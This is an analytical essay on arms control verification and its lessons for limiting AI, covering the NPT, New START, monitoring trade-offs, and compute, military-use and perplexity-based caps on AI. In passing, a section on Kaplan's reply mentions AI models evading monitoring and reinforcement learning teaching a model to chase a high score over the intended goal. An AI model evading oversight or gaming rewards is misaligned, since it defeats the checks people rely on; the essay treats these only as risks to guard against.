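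Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology remained hard to distinguish. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) noted in 1957 that a country with large civilian reactors and processing plants needed relatively little further investment to start a weapons programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore banned the weapons but let states keep producing the material for them, provided that international inspectors could check its use. States accepted these inspections partly because they revealed little. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the nuclear industry, but they raised no concern about the rest of the country's defences. They also saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

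Ships are widely used, but warships are easy to tell from civilian ships. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections, because heavy guns, armour and a slower, specialised method of construction made warships recognisable. When states needed closer inspection of other widely used weapons, they restricted the inspections. The Korean armistice let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed highly intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period.

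Vaynman and Volpe call the remaining combination the dead zone, because states need intrusive inspections to verify limits, but those inspections would reveal too much sensitive information. Space technology moved into the dead zone during the 1970s. Early satellites had few uses, and American officials were confident they could spot an orbiting weapon, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains no verification provisions. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and militaries and businesses had begun to rely on satellites.

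The United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal information that would put military and civilian programmes at unacceptable risk.

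Some scholars blame worsening relations between the superpowers instead. That explanation fits the 1970s poorly, because the two governments signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979 while the satellite talks were stalling. It may explain more of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration was planning missile defences in space, since a government that wants a weapon has a motive to stress how hard a ban would be to verify.

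### What the record shows about profitable technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology with which modern states have armed themselves, and checked their list against the arms control agreements signed between 1816 and 2010. They found 24 technologies, five of which changed category over time, for a total of 29 episodes. They scored each episode from a case study, assuming all else was equal. They accept that the balance of power and domestic politics also matter, and claim only that technology has a separate effect.

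They judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory and that one, biological weapons since 1953, supports it moderately. States banned biological weapons, but the treaty has no verification protocol. They consider the other five neutral because victors imposed the limits on airships, railcars and torpedoes, and states had other reasons not to limit early firearms or hypersonic vehicles.

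A theory with no counterexamples in 29 episodes deserves some suspicion, especially when the same people scored the causes and the outcomes. The scoring is also uneven in places. The list records no attempt to limit either motor vehicles or hypersonic vehicles, yet motor vehicles count as strong support for the theory and hypersonic vehicles count as neutral.

The table suggests that distinguishability matters more than integration. Observers could easily tell military from civilian use in 18 episodes, and all 18 produced some kind of agreement, however widespread the technology was. Only 4 of the other 11 episodes did. But an "agreement" here may restrict very little, and the count doesn't show whether anyone obeyed it.

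We can test only indirectly whether economic value made agreement less likely, using the score for civilian integration. Integration is related to economic value but doesn't measure it. A nuclear power station earns a great deal from a narrow use, and a cheap product can be everywhere and add little to national income. In the 11 episodes where military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, civilian integration made almost no difference. Two of the six technologies that civilians used widely came under an agreement, as did two of the other five. Outcomes differed much more by military integration. None of the four technologies that armed forces used widely came under an agreement, while four of the other seven did.

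These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and one pair of cases shows how much the classification depends on judgement. Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have identical scores: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless place biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons outside it. Only the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections, so each placement matches the outcome that the theory has to explain. Civilian integration alone evidently did not determine whether a treaty included intrusive inspections, but it did affect the terms, because chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets.

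This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to limit a weapon related to a profitable industry. But the naval treaties did not restrict merchant shipping, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the chemical industry to keep operating, so the record provides much less evidence about whether states would accept a limit that reduced an industry's income.

The study also leaves out the technologies that would best test this. Vaynman and Volpe exclude anything that is neither a weapon nor a weapons platform, such as electricity, microprocessors and manufacturing techniques. They say most of these would fall in the dead zone and no agreement limits them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. They also think states had little to gain from restraint here, which is close to the argument from income.

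### How policy can separate the two uses

How easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses depends partly on what governments choose to build. Vaynman and Volpe return to the example of missiles and space launchers in their later chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. American and Soviet planners put missiles in hardened underground silos at remote sites to survive an attack. To lift heavier payloads, the civilian space programmes kept large liquid-fuelled rockets on surface launch pads. Together these decisions made an agreement easier to monitor, although neither was meant to help inspectors.

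Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could now separate military from civilian AI on purpose. Armed forces could run their models on distinct hardware and isolated networks, train them on separate data, or add technical markers that commercial models lack. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set and enforce the standards.

The missile precedent is weaker than it looks, because moving a missile into a silo made it a better weapon, while armed forces that gave up commercial AI might end up with worse systems at a higher price. A government would then have to give up some military strength to make its military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and its rival would have to do the same.

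The AI inside weapons would be easier to separate from civilian AI than the AI used for military planning and weapons research. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that a military drone needs durable, secure chips and a model that can respond without a distant data centre, so it already differs from an office assistant. Military planning and weapons research have fewer special requirements and may use much the same models as companies do.

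Policy can also make the two uses harder to tell apart. *Dual-use security dilemma and the U.S.-China AI technology race* argues that foreign governments are less likely to believe that a technology is for civilian use if the state can direct private firms, or if the same companies supply both the army and the public. From the 1990s, the United States approved exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its armed forces. As China drew its firms and its military closer together, American officials found this distinction harder to maintain, and in 2022 they restricted advanced chips for the whole country. The thesis examines only one case, and American officials had other motives for the restrictions. But it suggests that a government can protect its industry's income by keeping that industry visibly separate from its armed forces.

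### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe's 2025 chapter places AI in the dead zone on both properties. Developers could retrain a commercial system for war in hours rather than months, and inspectors checking a limit on military AI might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system. AI could also move other technologies into the dead zone. For example, the naval treaties depended on warships looking different from cargo ships, but a crewless warship needs no living quarters, so it could look much like a crewless cargo ship.

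*The Manhattan Trap* makes an exception for a superintelligence project, which would not yet be integrated into the economy. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can detect. Developers could also train the system away from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would learn little about the armed forces.

The two works disagree less than they appear to, because they concern different distinctions. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an inspector can tell military AI from civilian AI. *The Manhattan Trap* considers whether an inspector can tell one exceptional project from all other AI, which could be possible from the size of a data centre without knowing the project's purpose.

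The paper acknowledges in its footnotes that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or achieve the same result with much less computing. The second may be partly happening. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A superintelligence project might still be enormous, but the size of a training run is becoming a less reliable sign of what a model can do.

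Hickey argues that the answer changes as a model moves from development to use. Integration matters mostly at deployment. Distinguishability varies at every stage. Hickey rates it very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, and high for the hardware that carries a finished system, such as a missile or an aircraft.

Civilian and military uses also become harder to tell apart as a model becomes more general. Hickey recalls that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy the Aegis missile defence system in the Black Sea, because Aegis would have done little against Russian missiles. Its narrow abilities made the American purpose believable. A system that could adapt to other missiles would not have reassured Russia in this way.

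If Hickey is right, an agreement on development should not depend on inspectors being able to tell what a model is for, though an agreement on deployment can, at least for weapons with recognisable hardware.

### Limiting military uses

A ban or cap on military uses would reduce income the least, mainly by cutting arms makers' profits. For this reason, Hickey prefers limits on weapons platforms to limits on models, and cites as a precedent the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could count those missiles, and could count armed drones too, but they would struggle to enforce a rule about the AI inside each drone because its owner could change the software after inspectors left.

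States could also restrict behaviour instead of the technology itself, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the dead zone. A ban on certain attacks would not reduce commercial income or require inspecting factories or code. But other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

The more civilian progress adds to military strength, the less limits on military uses achieve. Hickey describes this as a conversion rate, the percentage rise in military capability divided by the percentage improvement in civilian models that produced it. At a rate close to 1, commercial progress is also military progress. Hickey considered the rate low in 2024, but it has probably risen since, at least for cyber operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that its general models have developed transformative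 abilities in cybersecurity. Two states could fully comply with a ban on AI weapons and still compete for that kind of advantage.

### Limiting training compute

A cap on training compute, the computing used to produce a model, applies whatever the model is for. Large training runs consume a lot of electricity and water and give off heat, which satellites and other sensors may detect. The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few companies. According to Hickey, only the Dutch firm ASML can make the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. Inspectors might therefore monitor a cap without reading anyone's code.

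Hickey calls control of computing a "coarse tool" because it reduces civilian and military capacity alike. A cap at the size of today's largest training runs would leave existing products on sale, so states would give up little present income. But they would lose any income from larger models, which could be much of what governments think is at stake.

As algorithms improve, developers would get more from the same computing, which would gradually reduce the loss from a cap but also weaken the restraint. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A cap at that level would have allowed Anthropic to train most of its 2026 models unchanged. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap for it to go on restraining anyone, and it would eventually prevent firms from replacing products that already earn money.

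### Limiting capability itself

A limit on what models can do would avoid that problem, if the parties could agree on a measure. Pachocki proposed one on 22 November 2026. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its log-perplexity is its average loss over a text it has not seen, and a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.80 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.2.

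These small differences accompanied large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in writing. The abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. Pachocki argues that perplexity has stayed informative while ordinary benchmarks became too easy and fell out of use. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they can monitor AI better.

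Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They consider perplexity, used alongside other tests, the most promising basis for the thresholds. Pachocki had set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and nobody has said who would verify compliance.

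Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. His main objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and this can greatly increase its abilities without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

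| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, scores rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet while the loss hardly changed. Kaplan adds that developers could game the measure once it carried consequences. A cap on pretraining might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal.

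Pachocki had anticipated part of this objection. Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses he acknowledged, including that perplexity misses the gains from written reasoning and that companies test their models on different texts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company's models improved greatly in that time. Kaplan's objection therefore seems decisive against using perplexity as the only limit, though perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several.

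The same weakness makes a perplexity limit relatively cheap. Under a limit just below GPT-4's level, OpenAI could still have developed and sold its reasoning models. It would have lost the income from better pretraining, which has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. A limit that also covered reinforcement learning would restrain developers more, but it would cost more because customers pay for the abilities this training improves, such as writing software.

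Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors stationed at the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. This delay could preserve more income than a cap on abilities, because a company could still sell the model while it waited, though it would develop the next one somewhat more slowly.

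A company that accepts such limits alone also loses ground to its competitors. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, at "a real competitive cost". If every company accepted the same limits, they would not lose customers or researchers to rivals because of them, but they would still lose the income that better models would have earned.

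## Judging what monitored treaties have achieved

The designers of any new agreement need to know whether earlier monitored treaties changed what states did. The longest and best-studied record comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their plants and accounts for their nuclear material.

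In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states in the following decade. Four states had nuclear weapons then, and nine do now. Bressler (2021) reviews this history in two essays for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The first, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, notes that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea, the only member to leave, withdrew three years before its first test in 2006. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined.

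This record alone doesn't show that the treaty restrained anyone, since a state that doesn't want a bomb gives up nothing by joining and gains a good reputation and access to civilian nuclear technology.

### Comparing members with states that might have joined

Fuhrmann and Lupu address this selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They ask whether ratifying the NPT made states less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons between 1970 and 2000. Each observation is a country-year, such as Brazil in 1985.

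Fuhrmann and Lupu measure a state's prior willingness to commit itself by estimating how likely it was to ratify the NPT, given its record on treaties in general. Political scientists have long used voting records to place legislators on a map, with those who vote alike close together. Fuhrmann and Lupu treat ratifying a treaty much like voting for a bill, so a state's position on the map depends on which treaties it has joined or declined across many areas of policy. A state near those that ratified the NPT gets a high estimated probability of ratifying it too, whether or not it did.

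They then match country-years that have similar estimated probabilities and other measured characteristics but differ in membership. For example, two countries might each have had a 70 per cent chance of having ratified by 1980, but only one had done so, perhaps because the other's parliament was slow. If the country that had not ratified was more likely to pursue a bomb, a difference in willingness to join treaties could not easily explain it. Finally, they run a regression on the matched sample to estimate how much membership changes the probability of pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons.

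The difference they found is large. Bressler's second essay, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* (CSIS), gives the estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons as 6.65 per cent for a state outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent for a member. Fuhrmann and Lupu also found a significant effect on acquiring the weapons, but the evidence for this is thinner because so few states have ever acquired them.

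Fuhrmann and Lupu propose two ways the treaty could have this effect. First, safeguards reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing, so a state that cheats runs a greater risk of sanctions or attack. Second, membership gives the companies that run nuclear power stations a reason to press their own government to comply, because they want to keep their foreign fuel and technology. The statistics cannot show how much each contributed, since a state that ratifies gets both at once.

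The domestic mechanism matters for any technology that earns money, because a profitable industry will defend an agreement that protects its business. Companies that would resist some limits to protect their income can therefore help to enforce others. But the power companies had this motive only because the treaty let them go on selling electricity. An AI company facing a cap on its next model would have a motive to oppose the agreement.

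### Whether anyone can measure the effect

In the second essay, Bressler asks whether the NPT's effect is a "fundamentally unidentified question", the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke's term for a question that no available data can answer. The ideal experiment would compare the real world with one in which the treaty never existed. The next best would assign membership to countries at random. Nobody can run either experiment, and leaders' reasons for joining or staying out are also likely to affect whether they want a bomb.

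The CSIS essay illustrates the difficulty by describing several kinds of state that join the treaty. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure from allies or to obtain civilian technology, and inspectors and the threat of sanctions then held them back. In others, one government ratified the treaty and a later one regretted it but feared that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains all but the first kind, but every member has reason to claim that it never wanted the weapons, so researchers cannot tell them apart.

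Historians also disagree about when some nuclear programmes began and ended, because the programmes were secret. There have been so few programmes that recoding one or two can change a study's result. Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 earlier quantitative studies that tested whether the treaty was associated with proliferation. Six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

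This tally is puzzling. If states without nuclear ambitions were the most likely to join, members should have proliferated less even if the treaty did nothing, and most of the 13 studies should have found this. The data may be too sparse to show it. Or other governments may have pressured the states they most suspected into joining, which would make the treaty look less effective than it was. Selection could therefore have biased the earlier studies in either direction, so counting them does little to show whether the treaty worked.

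The best reply to Bressler's objection is to ask how large a hidden difference between members and non-members it would require. Fuhrmann and Lupu ran sensitivity analyses of this kind, and Bressler accepts that an unmeasured factor would need to be quite strong to reverse their finding. If the treaty had no effect and only states that secretly wanted the bomb ever pursued it, such states would have to be nearly six times as common among non-members as among the matched members to produce the gap between 6.65 and 1.14 per cent. If a third of the non-members secretly wanted a bomb, for example, fewer than 6 per cent of the matched members could have wanted one.

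An imbalance of that size is certainly believable before matching, since Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty and built bombs. Matching should remove part of it, but a state's general record of joining treaties follows its trade more consistently than anything else, and trade may be a poor guide to what its generals want. By 2000, so many states had joined that few non-members were left for comparison, and those few included these three. The treaty probably restrained some of its members, but by less than the five-sixths reduction that the estimates imply.

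The case histories give some independent support. Inspections helped to expose the North Korean and Iranian programmes, and other governments acted on what they learned. Several members cheated on the treaty, which is hard to explain if it merely attracted states that were already willing to comply. It also seems unlikely that sanctions and threats based partly on inspectors' findings made no difference to those members. Bressler concludes that the treaty made proliferation harder to carry out and easier to stop, which is a more modest and better supported claim than a percentage.

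### How far the result applies to other races

Fuhrmann and Lupu measured the effect of ratification, so their study is not proof that monitoring works. Non-nuclear members have to accept safeguards, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of inspections from the effects of the legal promise, the civilian benefits and the disgrace of breaking one's word. It also cannot show whether stricter inspections would have restrained more states.

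The study is also about states that might acquire a weapon for the first time. The United States and the Soviet Union were founding members of the NPT and kept building warheads for years afterwards. Nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them held by the United States and Russia, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). An agreement between the United States and China on AI would have to restrain two states that already have the technology.

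Stronger states may also have been responsible for much of the restraint under the NPT. Bressler, following the historian Francis Gavin, traces the superpowers' cooperation on the treaty to their surprise at China's first nuclear test in 1964. In 2015 Coe and Vaynman modelled the treaty as a form of collusion in which the superpowers held back their own allies. No state has comparable power over the United States or China. But superpower collusion can't be the whole explanation. Bressler points out that the NPT has lasted for more than thirty years since the Cold War ended, and that China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined in that period.

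The NPT also cost its members without nuclear weapons very little income, because they kept their civilian nuclear industries. In the two-state game, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rose steeply with the return a state gave up by complying. The NPT may therefore have worked with inspections that would be far too weak for a treaty that cut deeply into an industry's profits.

### What tighter inspection changed after 1991

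Until 1991, inspectors mainly checked that states were not diverting material from declared facilities, so they could easily miss undeclared ones. Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, had both. After the Gulf War, coalition forces found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a bomb. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

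The IAEA's board responded between 1991 and 1993 by affirming that inspectors had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material. Inspectors would now verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that strengthens safeguards in the states that accept it. By the time of Bressler's essays, 133 countries had concluded one.

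If stronger monitoring made a difference, inspectors should have become better at finding hidden programmes. Bressler's first essay names five members that tried to cheat, and how each programme became known is a rough test of whether they did.

| Member | How the programme came to light | What inspectors contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Coalition forces found it in 1991 | Missed it, then oversaw its destruction |
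| North Korea | Inspections helped to reveal it | Raised the alarm, but could not stop North Korea from leaving the treaty |
| Iran | Public exposure, then IAEA reports from early 2003 | Described it in detail and later checked compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Libya | The government admitted it in 2003 | Verified that Libya had given it up |
| Syria | Israel bombed the Al-Kibar site in 2007 | Largely missed the site |

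On this evidence, inspectors have been better at investigating programmes already exposed by others than at discovering them. They were not the first to find any of the three programmes that surfaced after 1997. But none of the three states involved had an Additional Protocol in force when its programme came to light, so these cases provide little evidence of how well the protocol's stronger inspections work where states accept them.

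The protocol therefore raises a new form of the selection problem that Fuhrmann and Lupu faced. States choose whether to accept it, and those with nothing to hide have the least reason to refuse. It may be mildly encouraging that the cheats stayed out, since this suggests they thought the new inspections might catch them. But it also means that we cannot credit the protocol with the good behaviour of the states that signed it. The largest benefit could be the programmes that governments never started for fear of inspectors, but nobody can count these because, as noted in the CSIS essay, such deterrence leaves no evidence.

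Fuhrmann and Lupu's study covers 31 years. Inspectors did not look systematically for hidden facilities during the first 21, and the Additional Protocol existed only in the last few. Whatever effect the study measured came mostly from the weaker inspection system, so the stricter one cannot have been essential to it. But a treaty whose members had more to gain by cheating might have needed the stricter system from the start.

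Iran shows how enforcement can damage the monitoring it relies on. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had by then produced about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it could quickly enrich further for weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026), the IAEA's director general estimated in March 2026 that a little over 200 kilograms lay underground at Esfahan, enough for about five warheads after further enrichment. He could not confirm this because Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites. Iran had still not let them in by May, according to Newsday, although it remained a party to the treaty.

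The strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but they also left other states less sure where the material for one was. A state that plans to punish cheating by force should expect to lose its inspectors when it most needs them.

### Why New START ended

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces. Unlike the NPT, it restrained two established rivals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

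New START's monitoring stopped working long before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. In February 2023 Russia suspended its compliance, arguing that it could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies were arming Ukraine. But President Putin promised to observe the treaty's caps, and the Biden administration also kept to them while taking some countermeasures, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

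The treaty ended in February 2026 because it had a term of ten years and allowed only one extension of five, which the two governments used in 2021. Any limits after that date would need a new agreement, formal or informal. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the caps for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* finds no sign that he replied to Russia before the deadline.

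Hours after New START expired, Trump explained why he had rejected an extension. He called the treaty "badly negotiated", said it was being "grossly violated" and asked for a modernised replacement (DW, 2026). He also wanted to include China, which is rapidly expanding its nuclear forces but refuses to negotiate limits while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, writes that the expiry left the two nuclear superpowers without any legally binding curbs on deploying strategic weapons.

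The treaty ended because it had run out of extensions, the war in Ukraine had ruined the relationship on which inspections depended, and the United States no longer wanted limits that didn't bind China. Income played no part, so an agreement can evidently fail even when the parties give up no income by keeping it. This also gives some support to the view that great-power rivalry could defeat an AI agreement even if the technology earned nothing.

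New START's lessons about monitoring are less clear. For almost six years after the last inspections, both governments said they were observing the caps, so on-site inspections may not have been necessary to keep the numbers down. Satellites could still photograph silos and submarines, and neither side could have built many new missiles quickly. But satellites are poor at counting the warheads inside a missile. Without inspections, the two sides had no agreed way to test an accusation like Trump's, which made such an accusation a convenient reason to leave.

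Rebuilding the system would also take people who know how to run it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that budget cuts at the State Department, the nuclear security agency and the office that oversees American intelligence have left the United States less able to carry out a successor treaty. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first three-way talks between the three countries' leaders and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Their statement set no timetable and did not mention an agreement to cut arsenals, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

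### The NPT after its 2026 review conference

The members of the NPT normally meet every five years to review the treaty. On 22 May 2026 the review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure mainly to a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

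That text was already much weaker than the first draft. The five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, had worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that were cut or weakened between the first draft and the fourth revision, including a call for a successor to New START, criticism of expanding arsenals and references to the urgency of disarmament.

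The treaty's 191 parties have the same legal obligations after a failed conference as before it, and the IAEA's safeguards agreements do not depend on a consensus document. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 also failed, and no member has withdrawn since North Korea. The failures are therefore weak evidence against the effect that Fuhrmann and Lupu measured. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) still calls the treaty's record on proliferation "by historical standards, impressive".

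Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' senior disarmament official, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other members would keep their promises while the powers neglected their own. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. A member that eventually left would probably do so because its security had worsened or because it thought the treaty's bargain had become unfair, and more inspections would solve neither problem.

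The nuclear powers are moving away from restraint. Chatham House notes that China's build-up is accelerating, that France has announced an expansion and that the United States has threatened to resume nuclear testing. All three are members of the NPT in good standing. The treaty commits them only to pursue disarmament, and no inspector checks whether they do.

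## Setting the level of monitoring for an agreement on AI

An agreement on AI would have to settle how much of their AI work countries must show each other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models the trade-off between transparency and security that this choice involves and compares the model with three periods of arms control.

### The least and the most that inspectors can see

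In the model, one state may arm, and the other may respond with an attack, a build-up of its own or some other costly action. In each period the first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to attempt to build a new weapon. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the second state detects it with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are in the country. Under an agreement, the second state offers the first better terms in their disputes and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. This deters cheating if

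δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here δ is the discount factor, *S* is the total that the agreement saves the two states, and *G* is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than after punishment. The left side is the reward that a cheating state would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance that the other state finds out. The right side is the expected gain from the attempt, minus its cost.

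As an illustration, suppose that δ is 0.9, *S* is 3, *G* is 5 and *k* is 0.05. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, a detection probability of about 5 per cent is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the detection probability must be about 14 per cent. A state whose satellites and spies would detect 10 per cent of attempts would need inspectors only in the second case.

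Inspections are risky because inspectors may also learn how to attack a base or which forces are weak. Their government cannot credibly promise never to use that knowledge. If it learned enough, it would gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. The other state would foresee this and refuse to let the inspectors in. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better by breaking the agreement.

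Suppose an agreement needs a detection probability of at least 30 per cent, and the inspected state can safely accept inspections that achieve up to 50 per cent. Raising the probability from 20 to 40 per cent makes an agreement possible, but raising it to 60 per cent makes it impossible again. If each visit exposed more, so that the safe maximum fell to 25 per cent, no level of monitoring would work.

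If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, neither would be worse off than without an agreement, and both would avoid the cost of arming. This result holds only if the weapon has no economic return. In the two-state game described earlier, both sides preferred to race once the return was high enough, even with inspections.

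### Three periods of arms control

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman, following Gregory Koblentz's research, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging plots against him. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites connected with his security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

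Between the world wars, Britain wanted to hide its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover dangerously low stocks of war material. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it learned of the shortages. They therefore resisted inspections of land and air forces, although Allied inspectors had successfully monitored German disarmament after the First World War.

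The INF Treaty shows how changing the inspections can make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own plants. In the second round of talks it proposed to inspect only one production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment of this kind, which inspectors used to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the outwardly identical but permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

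According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in some very large races, but not how much of the spending it caused. Governments can also cite secrecy to avoid limits that they dislike for other reasons. The INF talks are the best evidence, because the two sides reached agreement after redesigning the inspections, although Soviet policy was also changing in many other ways.

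### Commercial secrets and the cost of a simpler ban

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a lost secret hurts a state only if the agreement breaks down and a conflict follows. Losing a commercial secret can cost a company money immediately, because a competitor can copy a process even if both governments comply with the agreement. When a technology is profitable, the maximum level of monitoring therefore depends on potential commercial losses as well as military ones.

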